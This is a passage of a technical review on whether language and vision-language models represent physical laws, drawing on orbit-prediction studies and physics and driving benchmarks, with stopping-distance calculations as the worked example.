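The human brain uses partly separate networks for language and for reasoning about physical objects. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models develop a similar division. The researchers tested six text-only models, with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, on 46 kinds of task in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning.

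Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. In one pair, a flashlight shines on charcoal, which absorbs the light, or on a steel knife, which reflects it. For each neuron (a single unit within one of the model's layers), they calculated

importance = (activation on one question − activation on the other) × sensitivity of the answer

and kept the top 0.1% for each task. Two tasks of the same type shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, while tasks of different types shared 3.0%.

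The researchers then took the neurons that mattered for one task and, while the model worked on another task, replaced their activations with those from the opposite version of the question. When the neurons came from a physics task, accuracy fell by 16.0% on other physics tasks but by only 4.1% on tasks of other types. After some of these interventions, models wrote grammatical sentences that reached wrong physical conclusions, so a model's fluency is poor evidence that its physical reasoning is sound. Damaging the language neurons caused grammatical errors but left the models' reasoning mostly intact.

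Han and colleagues put two worked examples before each question in seven of their nine physics tasks because accuracy without examples was too low. The examples may have helped the models retrieve the relevant physics, or they may only have shown which answers were allowed, such as "absorbs" or "reflects". All seven tasks used the same layout, which could explain some of the neurons they shared. However, GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, did not show the same separation between types of reasoning.

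The study also left out questions that a model answered wrongly, so it locates the neurons behind correct answers but, unlike written physics tests, doesn't measure how often models get physics right. None of the physics questions described in the study asked for a number, whereas a driver needs to know how fast something is moving. In one task, for example, a block moving over tar is "slow" and a rock tumbling down a bare cliff is "fast".

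### A model that predicted orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts motion well has learned the law behind it. They used planets because Kepler had predicted orbits accurately, by treating them as ellipses, without knowing what caused them. Newton later found the force responsible, and his laws also explained many other kinds of motion.

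Vafa and his co-authors trained a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. The 109-million-parameter model learned to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

They then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation,

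F = G·m₁m₂/r²

where F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They trained the model a little further to predict force, giving it the correct values at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. A model that already represented masses and distances should have needed few examples, but its predictions at the remaining points were poor.

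The researchers repeated the test on thousands of simulated solar systems and used a computer search to find the formula that best described the model's predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was correct. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that bases its answer on the most similar known cases. The same search then recovered Newton's law every time, so the examples contained enough information.

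Vafa and colleagues preferred this kind of test to an ordinary probe because a probe may be able to read many different quantities from a model's activations but can't identify which ones the model relies on. Training the model further on a few examples shows what it relies on when it has to generalise. In a broader version of the test, the orbit model often gave similar answers for very different physical situations and different answers for very similar ones.

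An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such models instead learn enough about the board to predict a legal move, but lose some of the other information. Researchers trained models on records of games and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. This partial knowledge still helped with working out which player had more pieces. A transformer trained on game records was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training.

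Similarly, if accounts of wet roads and icy roads use much the same words to describe drivers slowing down and taking care, a model could predict those words well without distinguishing between the two surfaces.

The orbit model was not trained on text, so Vafa and his co-authors also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were trained on plenty of text about gravity. For each of five solar systems, the researchers gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. The models had to predict the remaining forces, and most of their predictions were poor. The models' ability to state Newton's law did not ensure that they would identify it in unlabelled numbers. But the test was small, and much more capable models have since replaced these three.

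### Kepler's ellipse or Newton's force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the orbit model's failure depended largely on choices made before training. Vafa's team had divided each axis of the map into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, much as a language model gives each word a code. At the start of training, nothing indicated that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501, so the model had to learn the layout of space from examples.

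The trained model learned the layout of the bins badly. When Liu and his co-authors probed its codes for the bins' positions, they got an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from a distorted map. In smaller experiments, fewer bins or more data gave a better map. Their fitted formula implies that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

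Giving the model ordinary coordinates instead of bins avoided this problem but caused another. Each prediction became part of the input for the next, so small errors grew until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding small random errors to the past positions during training made the model less sensitive to errors in its earlier predictions. With this change, it predicted orbits better than the models that used bins.

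Even then, the model didn't always learn Newton's law. When the model was given 100 past positions, a probe of its activations recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When Liu's team limited the input to the last two positions, the probe recovered the force more precisely (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

Newton's laws explain why two positions can be enough. Over a short time step Δt,

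next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last bends its path towards the sun. With only two positions, the model can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to calculate something equivalent to the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and extend it, much as Kepler might have done.

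The model that used the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Training only for accurate prediction can therefore favour a model that fits a curve to the motion over one that calculates the force causing it. A world model for driving could likewise predict realistic scenes without representing the forces on the car.

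The two studies are compatible. Vafa's team showed that one transformer made excellent predictions without learning a usable law of force, and Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer can represent force if its designers set up the input suitably. Liu's evidence comes from probes, which Vafa's team consider insufficient, although a model that predicts accurately from two positions has few ways to do so without calculating the acceleration. Liu's team also made the problem easier by giving every sun the same pull. In Vafa's simulations the sun's mass varied tenfold, and two positions alone aren't enough to calculate how strongly a particular sun pulls.

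### Good predictions on an unfamiliar road

The orbit models learned from coordinates, so their failures are not direct evidence about learning from text. A language model doesn't have to discover the braking-distance formula, v²/(2μg), from examples, because it can read it in a textbook. The orbit experiments are more relevant to the next stage of building a driving system, when engineers train a model to copy recorded human driving. That model could also predict well without using the formula it has read.

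If the drivers in the recordings usually brake gently, at 3 m/s², they stop from 50 km/h in about 32 m. This deceleration needs a friction coefficient (μ) of only about 0.31, so they stop in the same distance on a dry road with μ = 0.7 and a wet one with μ = 0.5. A model could learn that cars at this speed need 32 m and be right in almost every recording without representing friction. On ice with μ = 0.1, the car needs 98 m, and a model that began braking 32 m before a junction would overshoot by 66 m.

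More recordings of ordinary driving wouldn't correct this error, because gentle braking reveals little about the available grip. Enough recordings of icy roads at different speeds would help. A model that used the stopping formula would need much less new data, since only the value of μ changes. Liu's team speculate that models that learn the underlying law will cope better with unfamiliar conditions in general.

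A driver doesn't necessarily need Newton's laws. People can decide when to brake using tau, an estimate of the time to collision based on how quickly the image of the obstacle ahead expands. A rule of thumb like this can be enough for a machine too, unless the road has less grip than the rule requires.

Liu's remedy of a very short memory would not suit a car, because a model has to infer the friction coefficient, just as it has to infer the mass of an unknown sun. Two positions are enough to calculate a car's speed, but not how well its tyres grip. To estimate grip, the model needs a record of how the car responded the last time it braked or turned hard, or some other clue, such as the air temperature.

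Vafa's method suggests a way to test whether a driving model has learned the formula for stopping distance. Researchers could train the model a little further on a few emergency stops from 30 km/h on ice, where a car needs about 35 m to brake if the friction coefficient is 0.1, and then ask for the braking distance from 60 km/h. A model that relies on the formula should predict about 142 m, four times as far. A model that has learned only that ice adds some distance, or that distance is proportional to speed, would predict a much shorter distance.

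## Written tests of physical reasoning and stopping distances

The most direct way to test whether a language model can use the stopping-distance formula is to ask it a question that requires the formula. Much of the evidence about language models and physics comes from written tests like this, because they need neither a camera nor a car. Their weakness is that the question writer has already done a large part of a driver's job by turning the scene into words, and often into numbers.

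### Five kinds of error

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the mistakes researchers had found in models' reasoning. In written physics, it lists mistakes involving objects' attributes, spatial relations, simple physical laws, *affordances* (the actions an object makes possible) and multi-step calculations.

Their examples of the first three date from 2023. Three models, one of them from OpenAI, denied that flannel is more malleable than a baseball. Models answered correctly that a light bulb inside a house isn't bigger than the house, but when asked about a house inside a light bulb, they still said that the bulb wasn't bigger. ChatGPT gave the right acceleration for a teddy bear at the top of its flight, 9.8 m/s² downwards, but added that no net force acts on the bear there, which would mean that it doesn't accelerate. Several generations of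 newer models have since replaced the ones that made these mistakes.

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) gives a more recent example, about affordances. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in a longer calculation about where the pieces of a projectile land after it explodes in flight. While all the pieces are in the air, their centre of mass follows the path the whole projectile would have taken. GPT-5.6-Sol wrongly applied this rule to the landing points in all four of its attempts. The pieces can land at different times, so their landing points don't show where they all were at any one moment.

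### Textbook physics in 2026

Errors like this one have become rare on textbook questions. Ansari's team, based mainly at Yale, had physicists check six physics tests on which leading models appeared to do badly. Three of the tests consist mostly of textbook-style exercises and exam questions, which the models answered without a calculator or other tools. The physicists reviewed 152 questions from these three tests that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, and they attributed only four of the failures to the model. In the rest, the question or its official answer was faulty, or the grading software had rejected a correct answer. For example, the software gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was written in the equivalent form √6·P/18.

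After the physicists removed faulty questions and corrected the grading, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 85% and 95% on these three tests. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on one of them rose from 13% to 95%. A stopping-distance problem that gives all the numbers is easier than most of these questions, so by late 2026 a leading model with room to work through the steps should rarely get one wrong.

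The questions came largely from public sources, however, and the models may have seen some of them in training. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, avoided this problem by inventing worlds with different laws. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read descriptions of what happens in each world, worked out rules and used them to predict new cases. In the most complicated world, they almost never got the direction of a change wrong but often got its size wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics, and none of the 15 runs passed. When a run contained an error, the model's own review missed it at least two-thirds of the time.

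Real roads obey ordinary physics, so reverting to it would usually not harm a driver. The difference between knowing an effect's direction and knowing its size matters more, because the right braking point depends on the size. Zhang's result also suggests that asking a model to check its own stopping distance is a weak safeguard.

### Everyday physical sense

Leading models now answer most simple questions correctly too, though not every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when a model had to answer all four versions of a question correctly on all four tries. Only 16 of the questions test everyday physics, too few for a firm conclusion. Kelly's team also chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the scores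 don't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

The car-wash question shows one way models can go wrong despite knowing the relevant facts. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly seven models with downloadable weights leaned towards each answer. Six preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. The models were responding mainly to the stated distance. Hiding or contradicting it moved every model towards driving, while changing the goal had smaller and less consistent effects.

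*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that combine many numbers with something impossible, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go along with the request only 55% of the time. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went along anyway in 44% of cases. Models did worse when a request contained more numbers. They usually knew the physical facts when the researchers asked about those alone. The requests were chosen because they had fooled a strong model, so these failure rates too are higher than a user would normally see.

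Jo found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered the car-wash question correctly in 20 tries with a bare prompt, but was right 85% of the time when the prompt told it to describe the situation and the task before choosing an action. Giving it details about the car and where it was parked raised the score to only 30%. The result comes from one question and one model, but it suggests that a driving prompt should tell the model to consider what could make the road slippery before it estimates a stopping distance.

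### AgentDrive's questions about driving

*AgentDrive*, the collection of driving scenarios and questions introduced earlier, tests physics as it applies to driving. Each scenario starts with choices for seven features: the type of situation, the driver's behaviour, the environment, the road layout, the objective, the difficulty and the amount of traffic. A language model turns these choices into a structured file that gives details such as the vehicles' speeds and positions. Other software checks the file, and a simulator can then run the scenario.

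To make the multiple-choice questions, a language model first turns the file into a description of 10 to 12 sentences. It then writes five questions about the description, one in each of five styles. Each question is at most 25 words long and has four possible answers. The model marks one answer as correct and gives a short reason.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the fifty models that Ferrag and colleagues tested.

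| Style | What the question asks for | GPT-5 Chat | Qwen3 235B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A traffic rule or safe habit | 100 | 87.5 | 85 | 10 |
| Scenario | The main risk or priority | 92.5 | 97.5 | 95 | 10 |
| Comparative | The safest of several manoeuvres | 92.5 | 92.5 | 75 | 22.5 |
| Hybrid | A calculation plus a safety margin | 70 | 60 | 0 | 5 |
| Physics | A calculation, such as a stopping distance | 50 | 67.5 | 0 | 10 |

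GPT-5 Chat answered every policy question correctly but only half of the physics questions. Qwen3 235B had the highest physics score of any model, at 67.5%. Ferrag and colleagues report that even the best models often overestimated or underestimated stopping distances, and conclude that language models lack "numerical grounding". Taken at face value, the scores show that a model can know the rules of the road without being able to work out when to brake.

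### Why the physics scores are hard to interpret

The test limited each answer to 16 *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model writes. That is enough to name an option but not to work through a stopping distance. The limit matters much less for policy questions, which mostly require recalling or recognising a rule. The gap between GPT-5 Chat's two scores may therefore be due as much to the token limit as to any weakness in physics.

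Kelly and colleagues found that more reasoning can make a large difference to a model's accuracy. They ran Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, using an average of about 6,600 reasoning tokens per question, and at low effort, using 29. At low effort, the share of mathematical and symbolic questions it answered correctly every time fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. On questions about images, the share fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

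Several of AgentDrive's physics scores are too low for ignorance to explain. Guessing among four options should get about 25% right, but nine models scored less than that. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 10% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero, while Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, scored 30%. The stronger models probably started writing out a calculation and reached the length limit before they named an option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% on scenario questions, which don't call for a calculation.

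GPT-OSS-120B's results support this explanation. It scored 11.5% overall on AgentDrive, but in *The Model Says Walk* it was the only one of the seven models that favored driving to the car wash. That study measured each model's preference from the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers, so no written answer could be cut short.

The test was also small. Ferrag and colleagues' results table lists 2,000 samples, but the scores for each style move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 questions per style, or 200 in all. With 400 questions per style, the steps could be as small as a quarter of a point. (The 2,000 may be the number of answers per style, since fifty models each answered 40 questions.) With 40 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Luck could explain why Qwen3 235B got 27 physics questions right and GPT-5 Chat got 20, but it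 can't plausibly explain why GPT-5 Chat got all 40 policy questions right and only 20 physics questions.

The answer key may well contain mistakes too. The models that wrote the questions, among them GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, also decided which answers were correct. They worked from the descriptions, so the key doesn't come from the simulator. Software checked details such as whether the four options differed and whether a physics question contained numbers. Ferrag and colleagues mention a further cross-check for correctness, but the specific checks they list don't recalculate any answers. If the model that wrote a question made an arithmetic mistake, a tested model that calculated correctly would lose the mark. Ansari's physicists found faulty questions or official answers in all six of the tests they checked.

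For these reasons, the AgentDrive scores probably understate how well 2025 models could calculate a stopping distance when allowed to show their working. Newer models have since replaced those models. The token limit is still somewhat relevant to driving, because the car keeps moving while a model reasons, and a model that needs thousands of tokens to find a braking point may find it too late.

### The driving knowledge test

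Numbers were also harder than rules in a test with more room for reasoning. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) introduced a set of questions called DriveQA. GPT-4o wrote DriveQA's 26,000 text-only questions from the official driver's handbooks of all 50 US states and Washington, DC, and people then checked them against the handbooks.

GPT-4o scored 92% when it could reason step by step and consult relevant passages from the handbooks. It got 97% on right of way and choice of lane but only 77% on speed and distance limits. On a harder set of 1,249 questions, its overall score fell to 79%.

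Wei and colleagues also tested smaller models from 2024. Llama 3.1, in a version with 8 billion parameters, improved as follows.

| Help given to Llama 3.1 8B | All questions | Speed and distance limits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 54% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 56% | 55% |
| Reasoning and handbook passages | 61% | 55% |
| Reasoning, passages and further training on DriveQA | 88% | 73% |

Further training on driving questions helped this model far more than reasoning or handbook passages did, but it still did worse on limits than on the test as a whole.

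The researchers attribute the low scores on questions about limits to weak numerical reasoning. Memory may matter just as much, because people set legal speed limits and a model can't calculate them from a formula. DriveQA's text questions mainly test knowledge of such rules, so a high score is little evidence that a model can apply the physics.

### One question and several wrong answers

A worked example shows what a multiple-choice score can hide. Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h on a wet road when the driver sees a stationary lorry ahead and takes 1.5 s to react. How far does the car travel before it stops?

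The speed is 72 ÷ 3.6 = 20 m/s, so the car covers 20 × 1.5 = 30 m before the brakes act. The question gives no friction coefficient, so the model has to choose one. With μ = 0.5, a reasonable value for wet asphalt, the braking distance is

20² ÷ (2 × 0.5 × 9.81) = 40.8 m

and the total is about 71 m. The following table shows where various mistakes lead.

| Mistake | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
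| Wrong formula: leaves out the reaction distance | 40.8 | 41 m |
| Wrong formula: leaves out the 2 in v²/(2μg) | 30 + 81.5 | 112 m |
| Wrong friction value: uses 0.7, for a dry road | 30 + 29.1 | 59 m |
| Unit slip: treats 72 km/h as 72 m/s | 108 + 528.4 | 636 m |
| Arithmetic: works out 400 ÷ 9.81 as 48 | 30 + 48 | 78 m |

A multiple-choice test would mark all of these answers wrong, but they would have very different consequences on the road. The unit slip gives a distance so absurd that a simple check would catch it. The answers of 112 m and 78 m would make the car brake earlier than necessary. The two short answers are the dangerous ones. If the driver first reacted 41 m from the lorry, the car would still be doing about 62 km/h when it hit. The 59 m answer is believable, but the car would still hit the lorry at almost 40 km/h.

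A model can also choose a formula that is correct for a different situation, as GPT-5.6-Sol did with the exploding projectile. If the lorry is moving at the same speed as the car and brakes equally hard, it needs 40.8 m to stop as well. The car then needs a gap of only 30 m to avoid a collision, which is the distance it covers while the driver reacts. More generally, if the car slows at a₁ and the lorry at a₂, and both start at speed v, the gap must be at least

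v·t + v²/(2a₁) − v²/(2a₂)

as long as the lorry brakes at least as hard as the car. AgentDrive's physics questions can include both decelerations, so a model has to notice what the vehicle ahead is doing before it picks a formula.

### What calculators, code and simulators can fix

Song and colleagues' survey lists outside tools, such as physics engines and programs that run code, among the remedies for errors in physical reasoning. In the lorry example, a calculator would prevent the arithmetic mistake. A short program containing the whole stopping formula would also prevent the model from leaving out the 2 or the reaction distance. If the program asked for the speed in km/h and converted it, the unit error would be less likely. A simulator could also handle a lorry that brakes halfway through or a patch of ice in the middle of the stop.

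None of these tools would correct the answer of 59 m, because it is calculated correctly from the wrong friction value. The lowest and highest published friction values for black ice give the example car stopping distances of 234 m and 119 m. A calculator can compute both distances to many decimal places, but it can't show which is closer to the actual stopping distance on this road.

Tools don't guarantee that a model sets up the problem correctly, either. GPT-5.6-Sol had tools available when it made its mistake about the exploding projectile. Wu and colleagues' results suggest a similar risk in driving, since a request full of numbers can lead a model to calculate before checking whether the calculation makes sense.

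A model that identifies the road's friction as uncertain can still make good use of a calculator by trying several friction values and planning for the lowest. If the driver can see only 71 m ahead and the friction coefficient might be as low as 0.1, the formula gives a safe speed of about 38 km/h instead of 72. But the model will try 0.1 only if something has indicated that there may be ice.

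## Tests with pictures and video

A camera could in principle supply some of the quantities that written questions state, such as the gap and the speeds. When a vision-language model (VLM) answers a question about a picture incorrectly, it may have misread the picture, for example by placing a van 40 m away when it is 20 m away, or it may have read the picture correctly and made a mistake about the physics. A laser range-finder would correct the distance to the van but not a mistake about how braking works.

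### Turning pixels into metres

A video doesn't contain any distances in metres. A toy car close to the camera can look the same as a real one further away, so the viewer has to know the true size or speed of something in the scene to estimate other quantities. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of estimation with 3,355 questions about 569 short videos from computer simulations, a laboratory and the internet. Each question gives one quantity, such as an object's length, speed or acceleration, and the model has to estimate another. If objects move towards or away from the camera, the question also gives some distances.

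In one video, a yellow car moves across the picture, and the question gives its length as 5.67 m. The car is 135 pixels long on the screen, so each pixel corresponds to 5.67 ÷ 135 = 0.042 m. The car is 58 pixels wide, which makes its real width 58 × 0.042 = 2.44 m. The same scale converts its movement into a speed. Suppose that it moves 18 pixels in a tenth of a second. Its speed is then

180 pixels per second × 0.042 m per pixel = 7.56 m/s

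or about 27 km/h.

Estimating acceleration requires three positions at equal time steps, as it did for the orbiting planets, and the calculation magnifies small errors because it divides them by the time step twice. With steps of a tenth of a second, misplacing the car by one pixel in the last frame changes the estimated speed by 0.42 m/s and the estimated acceleration by 4.2 m/s². Measuring over a longer period reduces the error. This precision matters because watching another car brake hard is one of the few ways to judge a road's grip from a camera. A car can slow at about 1 m/s² on ice with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.1 and at 4.9 m/s² on a wet road with μ = 0.5, so an error of 4.2 m/s² would hide the difference.

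### Scores close to people's

Li and colleagues tested 21 VLMs. An answer earned a tenth of a mark for each of ten tolerances it fell within, the strictest being an error of 5%, and each model's score was its average mark as a percentage. The paper gives two different lists of tolerances. A model could score 50 with every answer wrong by 27% under one list, or by 45% under the other. Either error would be serious for a driver, because a braking distance calculated from a speed estimate that is 27% too low is only about half the true distance, and at 45% too low it is less than a third.

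The table gives scores for six of the models. The last four columns come from a smaller set of 161 questions, which Li and colleagues used to find out how the models reached their answers.

| Model | All questions | Smaller set, with video | No video | Known quantity altered | Guided steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 | 49.8 |
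| Qwen3-VL 32B | 46.0 | 50.1 | 37.2 | 34.0 | 23.1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.0 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 | 39.5 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 | 53.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.8 | 25.4 | 16.6 | 11.6 | 25.9 |

People who answered questions about 18 of the videos scored 55.6, slightly more than the best model. But they judged by eye, while the models received the exact pixels. Software that located the objects accurately and did the arithmetic above could score far higher than both the people and the models. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

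### Measuring or guessing

ChatGPT-5.1 kept about 70% of its score without the video, so many of its answers could have come from familiar values, such as the usual width of a car of a given length. Li and colleagues describe the effect of removing the video as modest for most models and conclude that the models rely mainly on what they learned in training. But the video must have helped ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which each lost about 15 points or more without it.

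The researchers also multiplied the known quantity by factors between 0.001 and 700 and left the video unchanged. If the question says that a car is five times as long, every other length and speed in the video should also be five times as large. Most models' scores fell sharply. When the question gave the yellow car's length as 5,670 m, ChatGPT-5.1 described this as implausible and estimated the car's width from the usual proportions of cars. Stanford HAI's article about the research, *AI Can't Do Physics Well* (2026), quotes Puyin Li, a lead researcher, calling VLMs "very successful guessers".

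A model may be right to doubt a 5,670 m car, since a driving system should be suspicious of absurd sensor readings. A more worrying example is a simulated basketball that fell with an acceleration of only about 1 m/s². The question gave the ball's diameter to set the scale, but ChatGPT-5.1 answered 9.8 m/s², the normal acceleration due to gravity, and its written reasoning contained no measurements. A car braking on ice also slows at about 1 m/s², and the ice may look like an ordinary wet road. A model that falls back on familiar values would make its largest errors on the roads with the least grip.

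For the guided steps in the last column, Li and colleagues asked each model for the known object's size or motion in pixels, then the scale, then the unknown quantity in pixels, and finally the answer in real units. Only three of the 21 models improved, and ChatGPT-5.1's score halved. Li and colleagues think many models couldn't measure the pixels reliably, so each mistake carried over into the next step. However, they scored only the final answers, so their results don't show how often each step failed.

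ChatGPT-5.1 could sometimes follow the method. In one attempt at the ordinary version of the yellow car question, it used image-processing software to draw a box around the car, took the length in pixels from the box and calculated the width correctly. Li and colleagues selected this example from several attempts, and other attempts at the same questions failed. Still, the example suggests that a model could score much higher if it had a separate tool for measuring.

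Most models did slightly better with realistic backgrounds, and they did better when a question involved several objects. The paper's explanation is that tiles, road markings and other objects help a model judge scale. In the Stanford HAI account, Puyin Li suggests instead that complex scenes give models more to base a guess on. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, but the difference matters for driving. A lane marking of standard width is a valid reference for measuring a gap, but a guess based on the type of street would fail when traffic was unusually fast or slow.

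QuantiPhy's cameras also stay still, unlike a car's. As a car approaches a van, the van grows in the camera's image whether it is parked or just moving more slowly than the car. To work out the van's speed, a model would also need the car's speed, which the car can supply directly.

### Questions that hardly need the video

Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) removed the video from a much larger set of questions in *ChronoPhyBench*. They collected more than 10,000 videos of real physical events, and Google's Gemini wrote questions about them. People with a background in physics then corrected the questions and discarded about 40% of them. The researchers also made a version in which the text contradicts the video. For example, the text might describe a train moving right to left when the video shows it moving left to right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

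| Model | Text and video agree | No video | Text contradicts video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.2 | 95.0 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 97.4 | 93.9 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 93.6 | 90.0 | 48.6 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 90.1 | 85.2 | 44.0 |

GPT-5.4 answered 95% of the questions correctly from their wording alone, without seeing the video, so its score of 98.2% with the video is almost no evidence that it understood what it saw.

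In tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 answered 93.7% of questions correctly when the text contradicted the video. This suggests that it could use the video when it had to, even though most of the ordinary questions didn't require it, and that the paper's claim that leading models often bypass the video entirely is too strong for GPT-5.4. The two smallest models in the table usually followed the text instead. A driving system built on a model like these two could be misled by an outdated map note or a mistaken instruction, even when its camera showed the correct information.

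Zhu and colleagues also made harder tasks that require the pictures. In one, the model watches the start of an event and chooses the next frame from six options. GPT-5.5 chose correctly 70.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 37.5%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. In another task, the model puts later frames in order. GPT-5.5 ordered three frames correctly 72% of the time but four frames only 40.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% and 4.2% for guessing.

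Models often chose a frame from too late in the event. For example, when a hairdryer was about to blow a piece of paper away, a model picked a frame in which the paper was already far off instead of one in which it had begun to flutter. The model predicted the outcome correctly but got the timing wrong, and a driver has to predict both correctly.

These mistakes may have causes other than poor physical reasoning. The models received only eight frames from each video, spread evenly over several seconds. In a four-second video, a car travelling at 50 km/h would move about 7 m between frames. A model may fail to predict the next moment because it can't tell how fast things are moving, can't distinguish similar frames or doesn't know what should happen next. The task gives the same score in all three cases.

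### Learning an unfamiliar rule by watching

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *InPhyRe Discovers*, test whether models can learn physical rules from examples. They introduce the test with a case similar to that of a driver who learns something about a snowy road's grip by watching other cars slide. The test itself uses simulated collisions that break the laws of physics, so that models can't rely on rules they already know.

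Normally, if a moving object hits a stationary one of equal mass head-on and no energy is lost, the first object stops and the second moves away. In one of the altered worlds, the first object keeps moving at its original speed. In another, only red objects break the usual rule. The model may first receive up to three example videos from the same world, with or without written questions and answers about them. It then receives the first frame of a collision and chooses one of four descriptions of what will happen.

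The 13 openly available models in the main experiment were weak even on ordinary physics. Without examples, they scored above 80% in only six of 39 combinations of model and type of collision. Some wrote that an elastic collision conserves kinetic energy but then failed to apply this. With three examples that included written answers, several did well, and Qwen2-VL scored above 90% in nearly all the altered worlds.

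But the models had learned mostly from the written answers. When the researchers removed the text and left only the example videos, almost every model's accuracy dropped considerably, in some cases to near zero. When they instead kept the text and replaced the videos with frames from unrelated videos, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 87% of the combinations of model and altered world. All the questions about one world followed the same rule, so a model could do well by choosing an answer like those in the examples.

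Ten people saw only the videos, usually one per world, and scored above 90% in many worlds. They had more trouble with conditional rules, such as the one about red objects. A driver faces a rule like this when the bridges are icy but the road between them isn't.

The models could probably see the collisions, because the scenes contained only a few plain shapes on a flat surface. Sreekumar and Boddeti also examined the activations of one small model, InternVL3-1B, and found that they contained enough information to identify which world an example came from, but the model didn't use it to answer the question. In a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, the last layer gave about a tenth as much weight to the image as to the text.

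The commercial models in the study were small or inexpensive. One of them, GPT-4.1 Mini, scored about 74% on ordinary collisions but 5% on the matching altered ones. The best models of 2026 may learn more from video. A written note that cars on this road are slowing at only 1 m/s² would probably help models like those in the study more than a recording of the cars sliding would.

### Misreading the picture and misapplying the law

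Mak, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicsMind*, looked for both kinds of mistake in models' wrong answers. They used real tabletop experiments and simulations to cover three topics from school physics: finding an object's centre of mass, predicting whether a lever will balance, and Newton's first law, which states that an object keeps its state of rest or motion unless a force acts on it. A scene for the third topic might show someone quickly pulling a sheet of paper from under an object.

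Mak and colleagues report scores from 25% to 85% across models and topics, although their table also includes a score of 15%. The 22 models they list average about 61% on Newton's first law, 48% on levers and 40% on centre of mass. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score, 85% on Newton's first law, and GPT-5 scored highest on the other two topics.

The questions on Newton's first law were probably easiest because half of them asked only whether an object would stay put. Most models got at least 80% of those right, but they did much worse when asked where the object would be. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% on the first kind of question and 10% on the second. Each score seems to come from about 20 questions, so small differences between models mean little, but an 80-point gap is too large to be luck.

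Some models misread the small labels that gave the masses on a lever. Others compared the masses correctly but didn't check whether the objects were on the lever. Mak and colleagues identified these mistakes by reading the models' answers, but don't report how often each kind occurred.

GPT-5 scored 70% on centre-of-mass problems shown in real scenes and 35% on simulated versions of the same problems. Since the physics was the same, the difference must have come from how the scenes looked. Testing a driving model only in a simulator could therefore be misleading, though in this case the simulator made GPT-5 look worse than it was.

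Training on large amounts of video doesn't guarantee better physics either. Mak and colleagues gave seven video generators the opening frame of each experiment and had them produce the rest. On levers, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time, the best generator, Pyramid Flow, showed the correct final position 48% of the time, and Sora 2 did so 40%.

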